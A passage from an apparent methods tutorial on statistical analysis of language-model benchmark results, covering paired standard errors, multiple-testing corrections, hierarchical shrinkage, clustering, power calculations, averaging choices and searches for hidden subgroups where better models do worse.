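4. Test whether the effects differ between subjects by more than chance would produce.
5. Only then interpret single subjects, allowing for the number of subjects examined.

Starting with the most striking subject reverses this order, and in a list of 57 results something will nearly always look striking.

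### Paired differences in one subject

For question i, let D_i be +1 if the intervention fixed a wrong answer, −1 if it broke a right one, and 0 if the result stayed the same. The estimated effect in a subject with n questions is the mean of these differences, and its standard error depends on how much they vary:

$$\hat\Delta_k=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i,\qquad \text{SE}_k=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (D_i-\hat\Delta_k)^2}{n(n-1)}}.$$

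The standard error is the typical gap between this estimate and the effect on an unlimited supply of similar questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this way of thinking about a test, as a random draw from a much larger set of questions that nobody has written down. (This is a different Miller from the one behind *Accuracy on the Line*.)

Suppose the intervention fixes 12 of 100 answers and breaks 6, for a gain of 6 points. The sum of squares is 18 − 100 × 0.06² = 17.64, so the standard error is √(17.64/9,900) = 0.042, or 4.2 points. The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from about −2 to 14 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight loss to a large gain.

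Pairing makes this interval much narrower. If the evaluator treated the old model's 60% and the new model's 66% as scores on two unrelated exams, the standard error would be 6.8 points, and an equally narrow interval would require about 2.6 times as many questions. Pairing helps because many of the same questions are easy or hard for both versions, and that shared difficulty cancels in the subtraction. Miller calls the reduction "free", but computing it requires the result for every question, not just two published totals.

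Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object to the factor 1.96, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT). The theorem says that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. They simulated tests with known accuracy and found that, with 100 questions, 95% intervals for one model's score contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. In paired comparisons on small tests, the intervals from all the non-Bayesian methods they tried contained the true value well under 95% of the time.

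A shortfall of 2.5 points is tolerable, but in a paired comparison the number of changed answers matters more than the number of questions. If the intervention fixes four answers out of 100 and breaks none, the formula gives an interval from 0.1 to 7.9 points. This excludes zero, even though four changes would all go the same way one time in eight if fixes and breaks were equally likely. If no answer changes, the interval has zero width, as though the effect were certainly zero.

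McNemar's exact test avoids the bell curve by calculating how often a fair coin would split the changed answers at least as unevenly. For 12 fixes and 6 breaks, that is 24% of the time, whereas the bell curve gives 15%. Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian interval, which starts with a prior (a distribution of plausible values before seeing the data) and updates it with the results. Their intervals had close to the right coverage even in small tests. The main simulations gave these intervals an advantage because the researchers generated the data from the same prior that the method assumed, but with mismatched priors the intervals still generally did no worse than the standard ones.

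### The subjects together

If all 57 subjects have 100 questions and the same 12 fixes and 6 breaks, the average gain is still 6 points, but its standard error is 4.2/√57 = 0.56. The interval now runs from 4.9 to 7.1. An intervention can therefore have an unmistakable effect on the whole test without a detectable effect in any one subject. For subjects of unequal size, with weights w_k, the formula is

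$$\text{SE}_{\text{pool}}=\sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2\,\text{SE}_k^2}.$$

The standard error of 0.56 applies to these 57 subjects. A claim about subjects outside the test also has to account for how much the true effect varies between subjects. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 7 points, the standard error becomes √((7² + 4.2²)/57) = 1.1, about twice as large.

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, show how much this choice matters on MMLU. They compared 15 models on 100 questions per subject, each in 100 prompt wordings. When they counted every combination of question and wording as a separate observation (570,000), they could tell the models apart clearly. When they used each subject's average as one observation, the ranks overlapped, and three models could plausibly have ranked fourth. Using each wording as one observation separated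 the models again, even with only 57 wordings. Results on MMLU therefore depend more on which subjects the test includes than on how the prompt is worded.

### Testing whether the effects differ

Suppose an intervention raises accuracy by 3 points in both professional law and medical genetics, and changes 18% of answers in each. The gain is statistically significant in law, which has 1,534 questions and a standard error of 1.1 points, but not in medical genetics, where the standard error is 4.2 points. Reporting that the method "works in law but not in genetics" would be wrong, because the effect is the same in both subjects.

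Cochran's Q compares the effects with each other. It adds up the squared distance of each subject's effect from the average, measured in standard errors:

$$Q=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{(\hat\Delta_k-\bar\Delta)^2}{\text{SE}_k^2},\qquad \bar\Delta=\frac{\sum_k \hat\Delta_k/\text{SE}_k^2}{\sum_k 1/\text{SE}_k^2}.$$

If every subject has the same true effect, Q averages K − 1, and the chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom gives the chance of a larger value. Here are two invented sets of results for four subjects, each with a standard error of 4.2 points:

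| | Law | Chemistry | Nutrition | Genetics | Mean | Q | Chance of a Q this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | +10 | +8 | +6 | −8 | +4 | 11.3 | 1% |
| Method B | +8 | +6 | +5 | −3 | +4 | 4.0 | 26% |

For method A, the squared distances from the mean are 36, 16, 4 and 144. They add up to 200, and dividing by 4.2² gives 11.3. This is above 7.8, the 5% threshold for four subjects, so method A probably affects the subjects differently. Method B also has a negative result in genetics, but differences as large as those between its results are common when all four effects are the same. For 57 subjects, the threshold is about 74.5.

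On a test like MMLU, Q can't be computed if any subject has no changed answers, because that subject's standard error is zero. The evaluator can instead shuffle the paired differences among the subjects thousands of times, keeping the number of questions in each subject fixed, and count how often the shuffled effects are at least as spread out as the real ones.

Q is also poor at detecting a single exception. If 56 subjects share one effect and the 57th differs by 14 points, the exception raises the expected Q only from 56 to about 67. That is below the threshold, so the test would often miss it. A low Q is evidence against widespread differences, but it cannot rule out damage to one subject.

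### Correcting for 57 tests

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. Across 57 subjects, that makes an average of 57 × 0.05 = 2.85 false alarms, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁷, or 95%. Two or three significant subjects out of 57, with no correction, are about what chance would produce.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, which gives 0.00088 for 57 subjects. To count as significant, an effect then has to be at least 3.33 standard errors from zero, which is 14 points in a subject with a standard error of 4.2. This keeps the chance of one or more false alarms below 5%.

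Holm's correction, which Neuhof and Benjamini use, gives the same guarantee and misses fewer real effects. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the intervention had no effect. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares them in turn with 0.05/57, 0.05/56, 0.05/55 and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged subjects, here to 5%. The evaluator finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most i × 0.05/57, and flags the i subjects with the smallest p-values.

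Suppose the five smallest of 57 p-values are 0.0002, 0.0007, 0.0011, 0.0030 and 0.0040, and the rest are above 0.05. Holm's correction flags only the first two subjects, because 0.0011 is larger than 0.05/55 = 0.00091. Benjamini–Hochberg flags all five, because 0.0040 is smaller than 5 × 0.05/57 = 0.0044. Benjamini–Hochberg is more lenient, so it suits a search for subjects to retest with new questions. Holm's correction is better for a published claim that a method hurts performance on medical genetics.

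An evaluator who named one subject in the written plan can test it at the ordinary 5% level, since that is a single test. Comparisons between several models also need correction for multiple tests. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such tests, includes a reanalysis of a public leaderboard in which a third of the gaps between neighbouring models are not significant after correction.

### Pulling noisy estimates towards the mean

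Correction decides which effects to report but does not improve the estimates themselves. The largest of 57 measured effects is usually too large, because it probably had luck on its side. A hierarchical model reduces this exaggeration by treating the subjects' true effects as draws from a common distribution:

$$\hat\Delta_k\sim N(\Delta_k,\ \text{SE}_k^2),\qquad \Delta_k\sim N(\mu,\ \tau^2).$$

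Here μ is the average effect and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects. The best estimate for one subject is then a compromise between its own result and the average:

$$\tilde\Delta_k=\mu+B_k(\hat\Delta_k-\mu),\qquad B_k=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\text{SE}_k^2}.$$

B_k is the share of its distance from the average that a subject keeps. Statisticians call the pull shrinkage or partial pooling.

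Q supplies an estimate of τ. With equal standard errors,

$$\tau^2\approx\text{SE}^2\,\frac{Q-(K-1)}{K-1}.$$

Suppose 57 subjects each have a standard error of 4.2 points, and Q is 84. Then τ² is 17.64 × 28/56 = 8.8, so τ is about 3 points and B is 8.8/(8.8 + 17.6) = 1/3. If the average effect is +2 points and the measured effect in medical genetics is −10, the shrunken estimate for medical genetics is 2 + (1/3)(−12) = −2, with an interval from about −7 to 3. A measured effect of −10 in a subject the size of professional law, with a standard error of 1.1, would shrink only to −8.6, because the larger sample makes the measurement more precise.

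Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, recommend models of this kind for AI evaluations. Their version uses counts of correct answers and has more levels: subdomains vary around a domain, and domains vary around the AI model's overall ability. They argue that analysing each part separately discards information and leads to overconfident claims. Bowyer and colleagues, by contrast, recommend treating each subtask separately, because questions from different subtasks do not come from one distribution. That is a good reason not to pool the questions as if they were alike, but it is not an objection to a hierarchical model, which gives every subject its own effect.

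With large samples the choice makes little difference. When Luettgau and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024, ordinary t-tests showed differences on a coding test of 1,000 questions and a reading test of 3,270, and the hierarchical model gave similar results. However, the hierarchical model treated the two models' totals separately, so it did not account for both having answered the same questions. An evaluator can make use of the shared questions by computing paired differences first and applying the hierarchical model to them. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses this method to check whether ending an evaluation early changes its conclusions.

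Luettgau and colleagues also say that a hierarchical model needs no correction for multiple tests, because it estimates everything at once. This is true only when τ is small. With an average effect of zero and τ of 3 points, the measured effect in a 100-question subject has to be about 14 points before its shrunken interval excludes zero, which happens to match the Bonferroni threshold. With τ of 10 points, 9 points are enough. The more the subjects resemble each other, the more the model limits false alarms, but it does not guarantee any particular rate.

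The two groups also disagree about priors. Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors so that the data alone determine the error bars. Luettgau and colleagues think uniform priors are often indefensible, since nobody believes that every score is equally likely, and recommend mildly informative ones. Their two-model example assumes that the spread between subdomains is probably around 0.1 on the log-odds scale, or about 2.5 points for a model near 50%. If the spread were exactly that, the estimate for a 100-question subject would keep only a fifth of the raw score's distance from the mean. Results from 57 subjects would probably correct a poor assumption about the spread, but results from four might not.

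*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces a toolkit for small evaluations, adopts non-Bayesian methods but concedes that one of its recommendations is evidence for the Bayesian approach. It treats reporting no uncertainty as a far greater risk than choosing the wrong approach. For a list of subject effects, a paired standard error and Holm's correction are enough to support a claim of harm, and the hierarchical model gives better estimates of each effect's size.

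### When shrinkage hides a real exception

Suppose the intervention truly lowered the model's score in medical genetics by 10 points, for one of the reasons in the previous section, and its effects on the other 56 subjects were nearly equal to one another. Those 56 subjects would make τ small. If τ is 1 point, B is 1/18.6, and the estimate for medical genetics becomes 2 − 12/18.6 = +1.4, a gain in a subject where the true effect was a 10-point loss.

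The formula assumes that true effects follow a bell curve, so if τ is 1, a subject 12 points from the average would be almost impossible. Shrinkage therefore works well when many moderate influences make the effects vary, but badly when one subject differs sharply from the rest, which is often the case an evaluator most needs to find. Shrinkage is strongest in small subjects.

A related assumption is that nobody could have predicted which subjects would differ. *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (2026) applies it to MMLU by treating the model's accuracies in the subjects of one domain as interchangeable draws. For an intervention this is often false, because the evaluator knows which subjects are close to the fine-tuning data. The model can include that knowledge by replacing the common average μ with a prediction from the subject's distance x_k:

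$$\Delta_k\sim N(\alpha+\beta x_k,\ \tau^2).$$

The evaluator can shrink each subject's estimated effect towards those of subjects at a similar distance from the training data. Using a distribution with heavier tails than the bell curve also helps, because it shrinks extreme estimates less. Neither adjustment is certain to work, so the evaluator should report each effect with and without shrinkage, and write new questions for any subject where the two estimates lead to different decisions.

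A shrunken estimate can be stable but inaccurate. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data with a hierarchical model than with a method that resamples whole clusters. But shrinkage makes estimates stable partly by keeping them near the average, whether or not the true effect is near it.

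### Questions that share a source

The standard error of 4.2 treats the 100 questions as independent. In MMLU's high school history subjects, several questions may refer to the same passage, and a model that misreads the passage can get all of them wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which first add up the deviations within each passage c:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_c\Bigl(\sum_{i\in c}(D_i-\hat\Delta)\Bigr)^2}.$$

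On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, clustering raised the standard error of a model's score from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, which has about three questions per passage, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51.

For planning, the design effect is easier to use. With m questions per passage and a correlation ρ between results on the same passage, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). For 20 passages of five questions and a ρ of 0.2, the factor is 1.34, so a standard error of 4.2 points becomes 5.6, and the 100 questions give about as much precision as 56 independent ones.

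Clustered standard errors need many clusters to work. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used mathematics problems generated from templates. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when they came from only ten. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the right score only 51% of the time, and resampling whole templates raised this only to 85%. Resampling repositories failed every time on programming tasks drawn from a single code repository. Using an estimate of ρ from earlier data to widen the ordinary interval brought coverage to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated sets of mathematics problems.

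A history subject with a dozen passages has the same problem, so its ρ should come from a larger collection of similar questions. The evaluator should compute ρ from paired differences, because subtracting one model version's score from the other's cancels much of what makes a passage easy or hard for both. The correlations Qiu measured are between scores, so they don't reflect this cancellation.

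### Several answers to each question

Many models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Asking each question K times and averaging reduces this noise. If x_i is the chance of a correct answer to question i, and σ_i² is the variance of a single answer, the variance of a model's score is

$$\frac1n\Bigl(\text{Var}(x)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\Bigr).$$

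The part of the variance that comes from the choice of questions does not shrink as K, the number of answers per question, grows. In an example of Miller's where x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, two answers per question cut the total variance by a third compared with one answer, and four cut it by half, but adding more answers can never cut it by more than two thirds.

Repeated answers to the same question are not independent observations. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives an example with 20 tasks, each run 20 times. Treating the 400 runs as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 points, while averaging within tasks first gives the correct 7.3. With the incorrect method, an evaluator could make almost any effect statistically significant by running the same 20 tasks more times.

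On a multiple-choice test such as MMLU, the evaluator can often avoid the noise by reading the probability that the model gives to the correct letter. D_i is then the change in that probability. Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, to reduce the noise, because doing so changes the model's behaviour and, in a true-or-false example, triples the variance between questions.

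### Several training runs

All the standard errors so far are for comparisons between two particular models. Fine-tuning also involves chance, such as the order of the training examples, so a second run of the same method produces a different model. A claim about a method therefore needs several runs. In the OpenBookQA protocol, accuracy in computer science after standard fine-tuning had a standard deviation of 3.2 points between runs.

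If the effect in a subject varies between runs with standard deviation s, and the evaluator averages over R runs on the same questions, the standard error is approximately

$$\sqrt{\text{SE}_k^2+\frac{s^2}{R}}.$$

With a question-based standard error of 4.2 points and s of 3 points, the total standard error is 5.2 points with one run and 4.4 with five. Extra runs help only modestly because most of the error comes from the shortage of questions. Variation between runs matters more for the pooled effect. If a lucky run raises every subject by a point or so, averaging over 57 subjects does not remove that gain. With s of 1 point for the pooled effect, one run gives a standard error of √(0.56² + 1²) = 1.15 points, about twice the figure based on questions alone.

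Q has the same limitation. A single run can show that the intervention's effects on that model were uneven across subjects, but another run might harm different subjects. Checking whether the medical genetics score falls again in the second and third runs would test this directly, and may be cheaper than writing new questions.

### How many questions a subject needs

Miller gives a formula for the number of independent questions needed to detect an effect δ. For right-or-wrong results in a paired comparison, where the intervention changes a share q of the answers, it becomes

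$$n=\bigl(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta}\bigr)^2\,\frac{q-\delta^2}{\delta^2}.$$

For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the two z-values are 1.96 and 0.84. The table gives the results for a 3-point effect.

| Answers changed | Questions needed, one planned subject | Questions needed, Bonferroni correction for 57 | Smallest effect detectable with 100 questions, no correction |
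|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 430 | 950 | 6 points |
| 10% | 860 | 1,920 | 9 points |
| 18% | 1,560 | 3,460 | 11 points |
| 30% | 2,610 | 5,780 | 15 points |

Miller's own example, which makes different assumptions about how scores vary, requires 969 questions, and he suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. Few MMLU subjects have nearly that many. Detecting the effect of an intervention that changes 18% of answers would require slightly more questions than professional law has. If the intervention changed only 5%, only the five largest subjects would have enough questions. The whole test, with its 14,042 questions, can detect an average effect of about 1 point when 18% of answers change.

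To detect small effects, an evaluator can merge subjects into groups planned in advance or add more questions from the original sources. More training runs or repeated answers to the same questions cannot make up for having too few questions.

The shortage matters most for claims that an intervention did no harm. Suppose it fixes 6 answers in medical genetics and breaks 6. The measured effect is zero, but the interval runs from −7 to +7 points, so a serious loss is still possible. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest setting an indifference margin in advance, such as 2 points, below which a difference has no practical importance. With that margin, the evaluator should claim that a subject is unharmed only if the whole interval lies above −2 points.

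Luettgau and colleagues propose instead counting two models as performing equally if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This criterion is too easy to meet, because an interval based on very few questions is wide enough to contain almost any other. With a margin of 3 points and 12% of answers changing, a subject whose measured effect is exactly zero would need about 510 questions to meet the stricter requirement.

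## Combining the subjects and finding what the average hides

Even with a change and an interval for every subject, an evaluator often needs a single number, for instance to choose between two models. That number depends on how much weight each subject gets, and it can hide losses in parts of the test, including parts that the subject labels don't identify.

### What each average measures

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on school biology questions and tests it on an invented exam with 1,500 questions in law, 150 in chemistry and 100 in genetics. Accuracy falls by 1 point in law and rises by 6 points in chemistry and 8 in genetics. The fine-tuning fixed 68 answers and broke 83 in law, fixed 12 and broke 3 in chemistry, and fixed 9 and broke 1 in genetics. Depending on the weights, these changes add up to a large gain, a small loss or almost nothing:

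| Summary | Weights for law, chemistry, genetics (%) | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro-average | 85.7, 8.6, 5.7 | +0.1 | −1.4 to +1.6 |
| Macro-average | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | +4.3 | +1.7 to +7.0 |
| Use by a legal publisher | 90, 5, 5 | −0.2 | −1.7 to +1.3 |
| Use in a school revision app | 10, 60, 30 | +5.9 | +2.4 to +9.4 |
| Worst subject | 100, 0, 0 | −1.0 | −2.6 to +0.6 |

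The micro-average is the mean over all questions. It shows whether the model gets more of this exam right, and here the gain is two answers out of 1,750. It suits comparisons with published MMLU scores, which usually count every question equally. But it weights each subject by how many questions the test's creators found for it, which has little to do with how much the subject matters.

The macro-average is the mean over subjects, each counted equally. It measures how much accuracy changes in a typical subject on the list, so it suits claims about breadth. It is less precise, because a third of the weight falls on only 100 questions. It also depends on how the test is divided into subjects. Splitting law into three subjects of 500 questions, each with a loss of 1 point, would lower the macro-average from +4.3 to +2.2 without changing any answers. MMLU has the same problem, since it counts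 psychology twice, as a high school subject and as a professional one.

Weighting each subject by its share of the intended use gives an average that estimates how well the model will do for a particular group of users. The publisher could set the weights by counting how many of its customers' questions fall into each subject. This only works if the exam's questions in each subject, such as law, resemble the ones customers ask. The publisher should also fix the weights before anyone sees the results.

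Researchers look at the worst subject to see whether the intervention did harm anywhere. "Worst" can mean the subject with the largest loss, as in the table, or the one with the lowest accuracy, as in Jiang and Teney's worst-group error. The largest loss is a biased estimate when there are many subjects. If an intervention has no effect on any of 57 subjects and each subject's estimate has a standard error of 4.2 points, the worst one will still show a loss of nearly 10 points on average. To avoid this bias, researchers can find the worst subject with half of the questions and measure its loss on the other half, or name the subject in advance. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that predict a model's OOD accuracy, uses the worst group as the test set in three datasets and identifies that group from earlier literature.

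### A measure of unevenness

A second number can accompany the average to describe how well it represents the parts. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, proposed one called HARMONY. Let w_k be part k's share of the questions, A_k the model's accuracy on it and μ the weighted mean accuracy. Each of the K parts gets a share p_k, which shrinks as its accuracy moves away from the mean:

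$$p_k=\frac{w_k\,e^{-((A_k-\mu)/b)^2}}{\sum_j w_j\,e^{-((A_j-\mu)/b)^2}},\qquad H=-\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\log p_k.$$

H is close to 1 if the shares are nearly equal and close to 0 if one part accounts for almost the whole total. The constant b sets how quickly the shares shrink, and is larger when the accuracies are more spread out. Uzunoğlu and colleagues group questions on which a model gives similar probabilities to the possible answers, instead of using subject labels.

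They computed HARMONY for 36 models on 19 multiple-choice tests. They then removed overly similar questions, removing more from tests with low HARMONY. Average accuracy hardly changed on tests with high HARMONY, such as the reading test BoolQ, but often changed significantly on those with low HARMONY, such as the medical test PubMedQA.

The measure does not show how large the differences in accuracy are. With three parts of equal size, accuracies of 40%, 60% and 80% give an H of 0.98, and so do accuracies of 55%, 60% and 65%, because b grows with the spread. Unequal sizes also lower H, so a model with the same accuracy in all three subjects of the invented exam would have an H of only 0.46. HARMONY can therefore show that one part dominates an average, but the evaluator still has to report the accuracies.

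### Searching for parts where better models do worse

Changing the subject weights cannot reveal a loss that affects only some questions in each subject. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed OODSelect, a method that searches for such hidden parts of a test. They wanted to know whether accuracy on the line, the pattern in which models that do better on ID data also do better on OOD data, holds throughout a test or only on average.

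They trained many models on the same ID data and measured each one's accuracy on held-out ID items. They also recorded whether model i classified OOD item j correctly (z_ij = 1) or not (z_ij = 0). OODSelect then looks for a set of S items on which the models with the best ID accuracy do worst. Let s_j be 1 if item j is in the set and 0 if it is not. Model i's accuracy on the set is

$$A_s(i)=\frac{\sum_j s_j z_{ij}}{\sum_j s_j}.$$

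Trying every possible set would take far too long, so the search lets each s_j take any value between 0 and 1 and adjusts them all gradually to minimise

$$\operatorname{corr}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{ID}}),\,\Phi^{-1}(A_s)\bigr)+\lambda\Bigl(S-\sum_j s_j\Bigr)^2.$$

The first term is the correlation across models between ID accuracy and accuracy on the set, after the probit transformation. The second is a penalty that keeps the set close to the chosen size.

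Salaudeen and colleagues used 710 to 4,200 models per dataset. They ran the search with 60% of the models, chose the best version of the search with another 20%, and computed the final correlations with the remaining 20%. A set selected because of chance errors by the first group of models should not show a negative correlation in the last group.

In Terra Incognita, models identify animals in pictures from automatic cameras, and the OOD pictures come from a new location. ID and OOD accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 over all 6,122 OOD pictures, but −0.77 over a selected subset of 1,000. Many pictures in the subset showed partly hidden animals or came from infrared cameras, while the other pictures more often showed a centred animal in daylight.

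The chest X-ray models learned from four collections to judge whether an image shows any abnormality, and the OOD images came from a fifth. Over all 71,433 images the correlation was about 0.86, while a plot of 55,000 selected images shows −0.60. (Salaudeen and colleagues' table gives −0.46 for the same number of images, and −0.83 for 50,000.)

For each dataset, the table below gives the largest listed set with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. Rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less.

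| Dataset | Models | Correlation, all items | Items in the set | Correlation, set | Rank correlation, set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1,800 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments (toxic online comments) | 710 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 (tumours in tissue) | 944 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 | 944 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
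| VLCS (objects in photographs) | 4,200 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Terra Incognita | 2,980 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS (objects in sketches) | 2,804 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | +0.35 |

PACS has the weakest result. Its set is small, the correlation only just reaches the threshold, and the sign changes from negative to positive when rank correlation is used. The sign also changes for hospital 5. Salaudeen and colleagues say that using rank correlations does not change their conclusions, which is true for the chest X-rays and the online comments but not for PACS or hospital 5.

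A test can have a positive correlation overall even if the correlation is negative over most of its images. Suppose the selected X-rays make up 77% of a test. The weaker of two models gets 70% of them and 50% of the other images right, and the better model gets 68% and 90%. The better model is only two points worse on the selected X-rays, but a drop that small can still produce a negative correlation, because correlation measures how consistently accuracy falls, not how far. Its overall accuracy is still higher, at 73% against 65%, because it gains 40 points on the other images.

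Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an article from MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science, that the best model on average could be the worst for 6 to 75% of new data. Those percentages match the sizes of the selected sets for PACS and chest X-rays. But a correlation of −0.30 or −0.46 means that better models tend to do worse on the set, which is a much weaker claim than saying the best model does worst.

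### Whether a search can always find a bad subset

A search through thousands of images might find a set with almost any property, so Salaudeen and colleagues compared each selected set with two others of the same size. One was random, and the other contained the most frequently misclassified images, to test whether the selected images were simply hard. The random set of 1,000 Terra Incognita images kept the original pattern, with a correlation of 0.89. The frequently misclassified images had a correlation of −0.24, much weaker than the −0.77 in the selected set. Among 55,000 chest X-rays, both comparison sets had a correlation of 0.84.

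These controls and the held-out models make chance an unlikely explanation for the larger sets. The researchers also ran the search with some families of model designs and tested the result on different families. The correlation on chest X-rays changed in strength but stayed negative.

The controls give less convincing evidence about the cause. Among the 1,000 hardest chest X-rays, the correlation was exactly zero, probably because almost every model got almost all of them wrong, leaving no differences to correlate. Among the 2,500 hardest images from hospital 5, the correlation was −0.48 and the rank correlation was −0.74. Difficulty or bad labels could explain part of the reversal in that dataset.

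Wrong labels are a particular concern because they can produce a reversal even when the models are not at fault. If a dataset labels a picture of a coyote as a dog, a good model will classify it as a coyote and be marked wrong, while a poor model may classify it as a dog and be marked right. Salaudeen and colleagues attribute the reversals to spurious correlations, which are features that help on ID data but mislead on OOD data, such as a hospital's markings on its X-rays. That is plausible, but showing it would require changing the feature and checking whether the models' answers change.

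The researchers also held out models but not images, so their result shows that other models of the same kind fail on these X-rays. A claim about a kind of patient would need new X-rays from such patients. There is modest evidence that the selected chest X-rays share a theme, since a label for pleural conditions (diseases of the lining of the lungs) applied to 68% of them and 61% of all images.

Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in their preprint's abstract that accuracy on the line is often an artefact of pooling unlike examples. In the published conference version, they softened this to "can be", which fits the evidence better.

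The researchers could not have found these sets by measuring embedding distance. When they picked the OOD images whose embeddings were farthest from those of the ID images, the correlations were often positive, such as 0.52 for ten PACS images. Embedding distance depends only on the inputs, not on how they relate to the right answers.

The reversal also disappeared in models trained broadly on images and text, with no further training on these datasets. Their correlations on the selected sets were positive, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon. Salaudeen and colleagues caution that this does not show robustness. The ID and OOD images may have been equally unfamiliar to these models, or the models may have seen the public datasets during pre-training. Large language models have the same kind of broad pre-training, so the reversals may not occur in them.

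### Evidence from multi-subject exams

The only text dataset Salaudeen and colleagues used has a single task, judging whether an online comment is toxic. They did not test language models on exams such as MMLU, but other researchers have looked for reversals in MMLU with different methods.

*LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) compares models' scores across 56 MMLU domains and finds that models that do well in one generally do well in the others.

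Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, analysed the answers of 1,000 open models to all 14,042 MMLU questions. They estimated one ability for the 3,153 questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and another for the remaining 10,889. The two abilities correlated at 0.965. Yet the top 50 models by overall score would leave out about 11 of the 50 best for STEM. Both results can hold because the leading models are close in ability, so small differences decide which ones make the top 50. The top 50 would change somewhat even between two exams on the same material.

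Paquin and Jain conclude that MMLU mainly measures recall of facts. They acknowledge that the STEM division is a rough stand-in for reasoning, since college biology requires much recall and formal logic is outside STEM. Their nine measures of a question's wording and logical structure also explained only 3.6% of the variation in difficulty. The finding about rankings is sounder, and it is a good reason to report STEM separately when choosing a model for technical work.

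Such correlations mostly reflect general ability. Paquin and Jain's models ranged from 3.2 million to over 180 billion weights, and almost any two academic subjects would correlate across that range. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) describes a way to remove this effect. As with effective robustness, the method takes a model's score on each OOD test and subtracts the score expected from its ID accuracy. It then correlates the remainders across models. Applied to law and chemistry, this would show whether models that do better than their ID accuracy predicts in one subject also do so in the other. A negative correlation would indicate a trade-off that isn't visible in the raw scores.

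*U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) groups the questions in MMLU and several other tests by difficulty. Among the smaller models, performance on easy and hard questions moved in opposite directions as models grew. The two trends roughly cancelled, so the overall score stagnated until both groups began to improve. The result concerns models from 2024 and earlier, but it shows that a flat average can hide large changes even when nobody has searched for the worst questions.

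None of these four studies runs a search like OODSelect on MMLU. Paquin and Jain's analysis could not have found individual questions that stronger models tend to get wrong, because their statistical model assumes that stronger models are more likely to answer any given question correctly.

Their data would be large enough for a search, but there are three problems. The models share no single ID dataset, so there is no obvious ID accuracy to correlate with their MMLU accuracy. Many of the models are near copies of each other, with only 50 combinations of family and size among the 1,000, so the held-out models would have to come from different families than the models used in the search. Finally, Paquin and Jain cite an error rate of 6.49% in MMLU's answer key, which would mean about 900 questions on which a better model may well score worse. A search would probably select many of these first,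 so people would have to check the selected questions before treating them as evidence of a weakness in the models.

### Choosing a model on the test

An average can also mislead when someone has used the test to choose the model. If ten checkpoints are equally good but their scores differ by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best score will on average be about 1.5 points too high. A developer who tunes a method on an OOD test also adapts the method to that particular shift, although the test is supposed to represent data the developer knows nothing about.

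*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) describes problems with how researchers used VQA-CP, a test of questions about photographs. Its makers divided an older dataset so that the usual answer to a type of question differs between training and test. For example, if most training questions that begin "Is there a" have the answer "yes", most such test questions have the answer "no". VQA-CP had no official validation set, and most researchers tuned their methods on the test set.

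To show the effect, Teney and colleagues built some deliberately crude methods. One guesses at random without using the picture, favouring answers that were rare in training. Another gives an ordinary model's second choice instead of its first. A third, closer to published methods, shows the model questions with the wrong pictures during training and penalises it for giving the right answer anyway. A setting controls the strength of the penalty. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The ID results come from training questions that the researchers held out.

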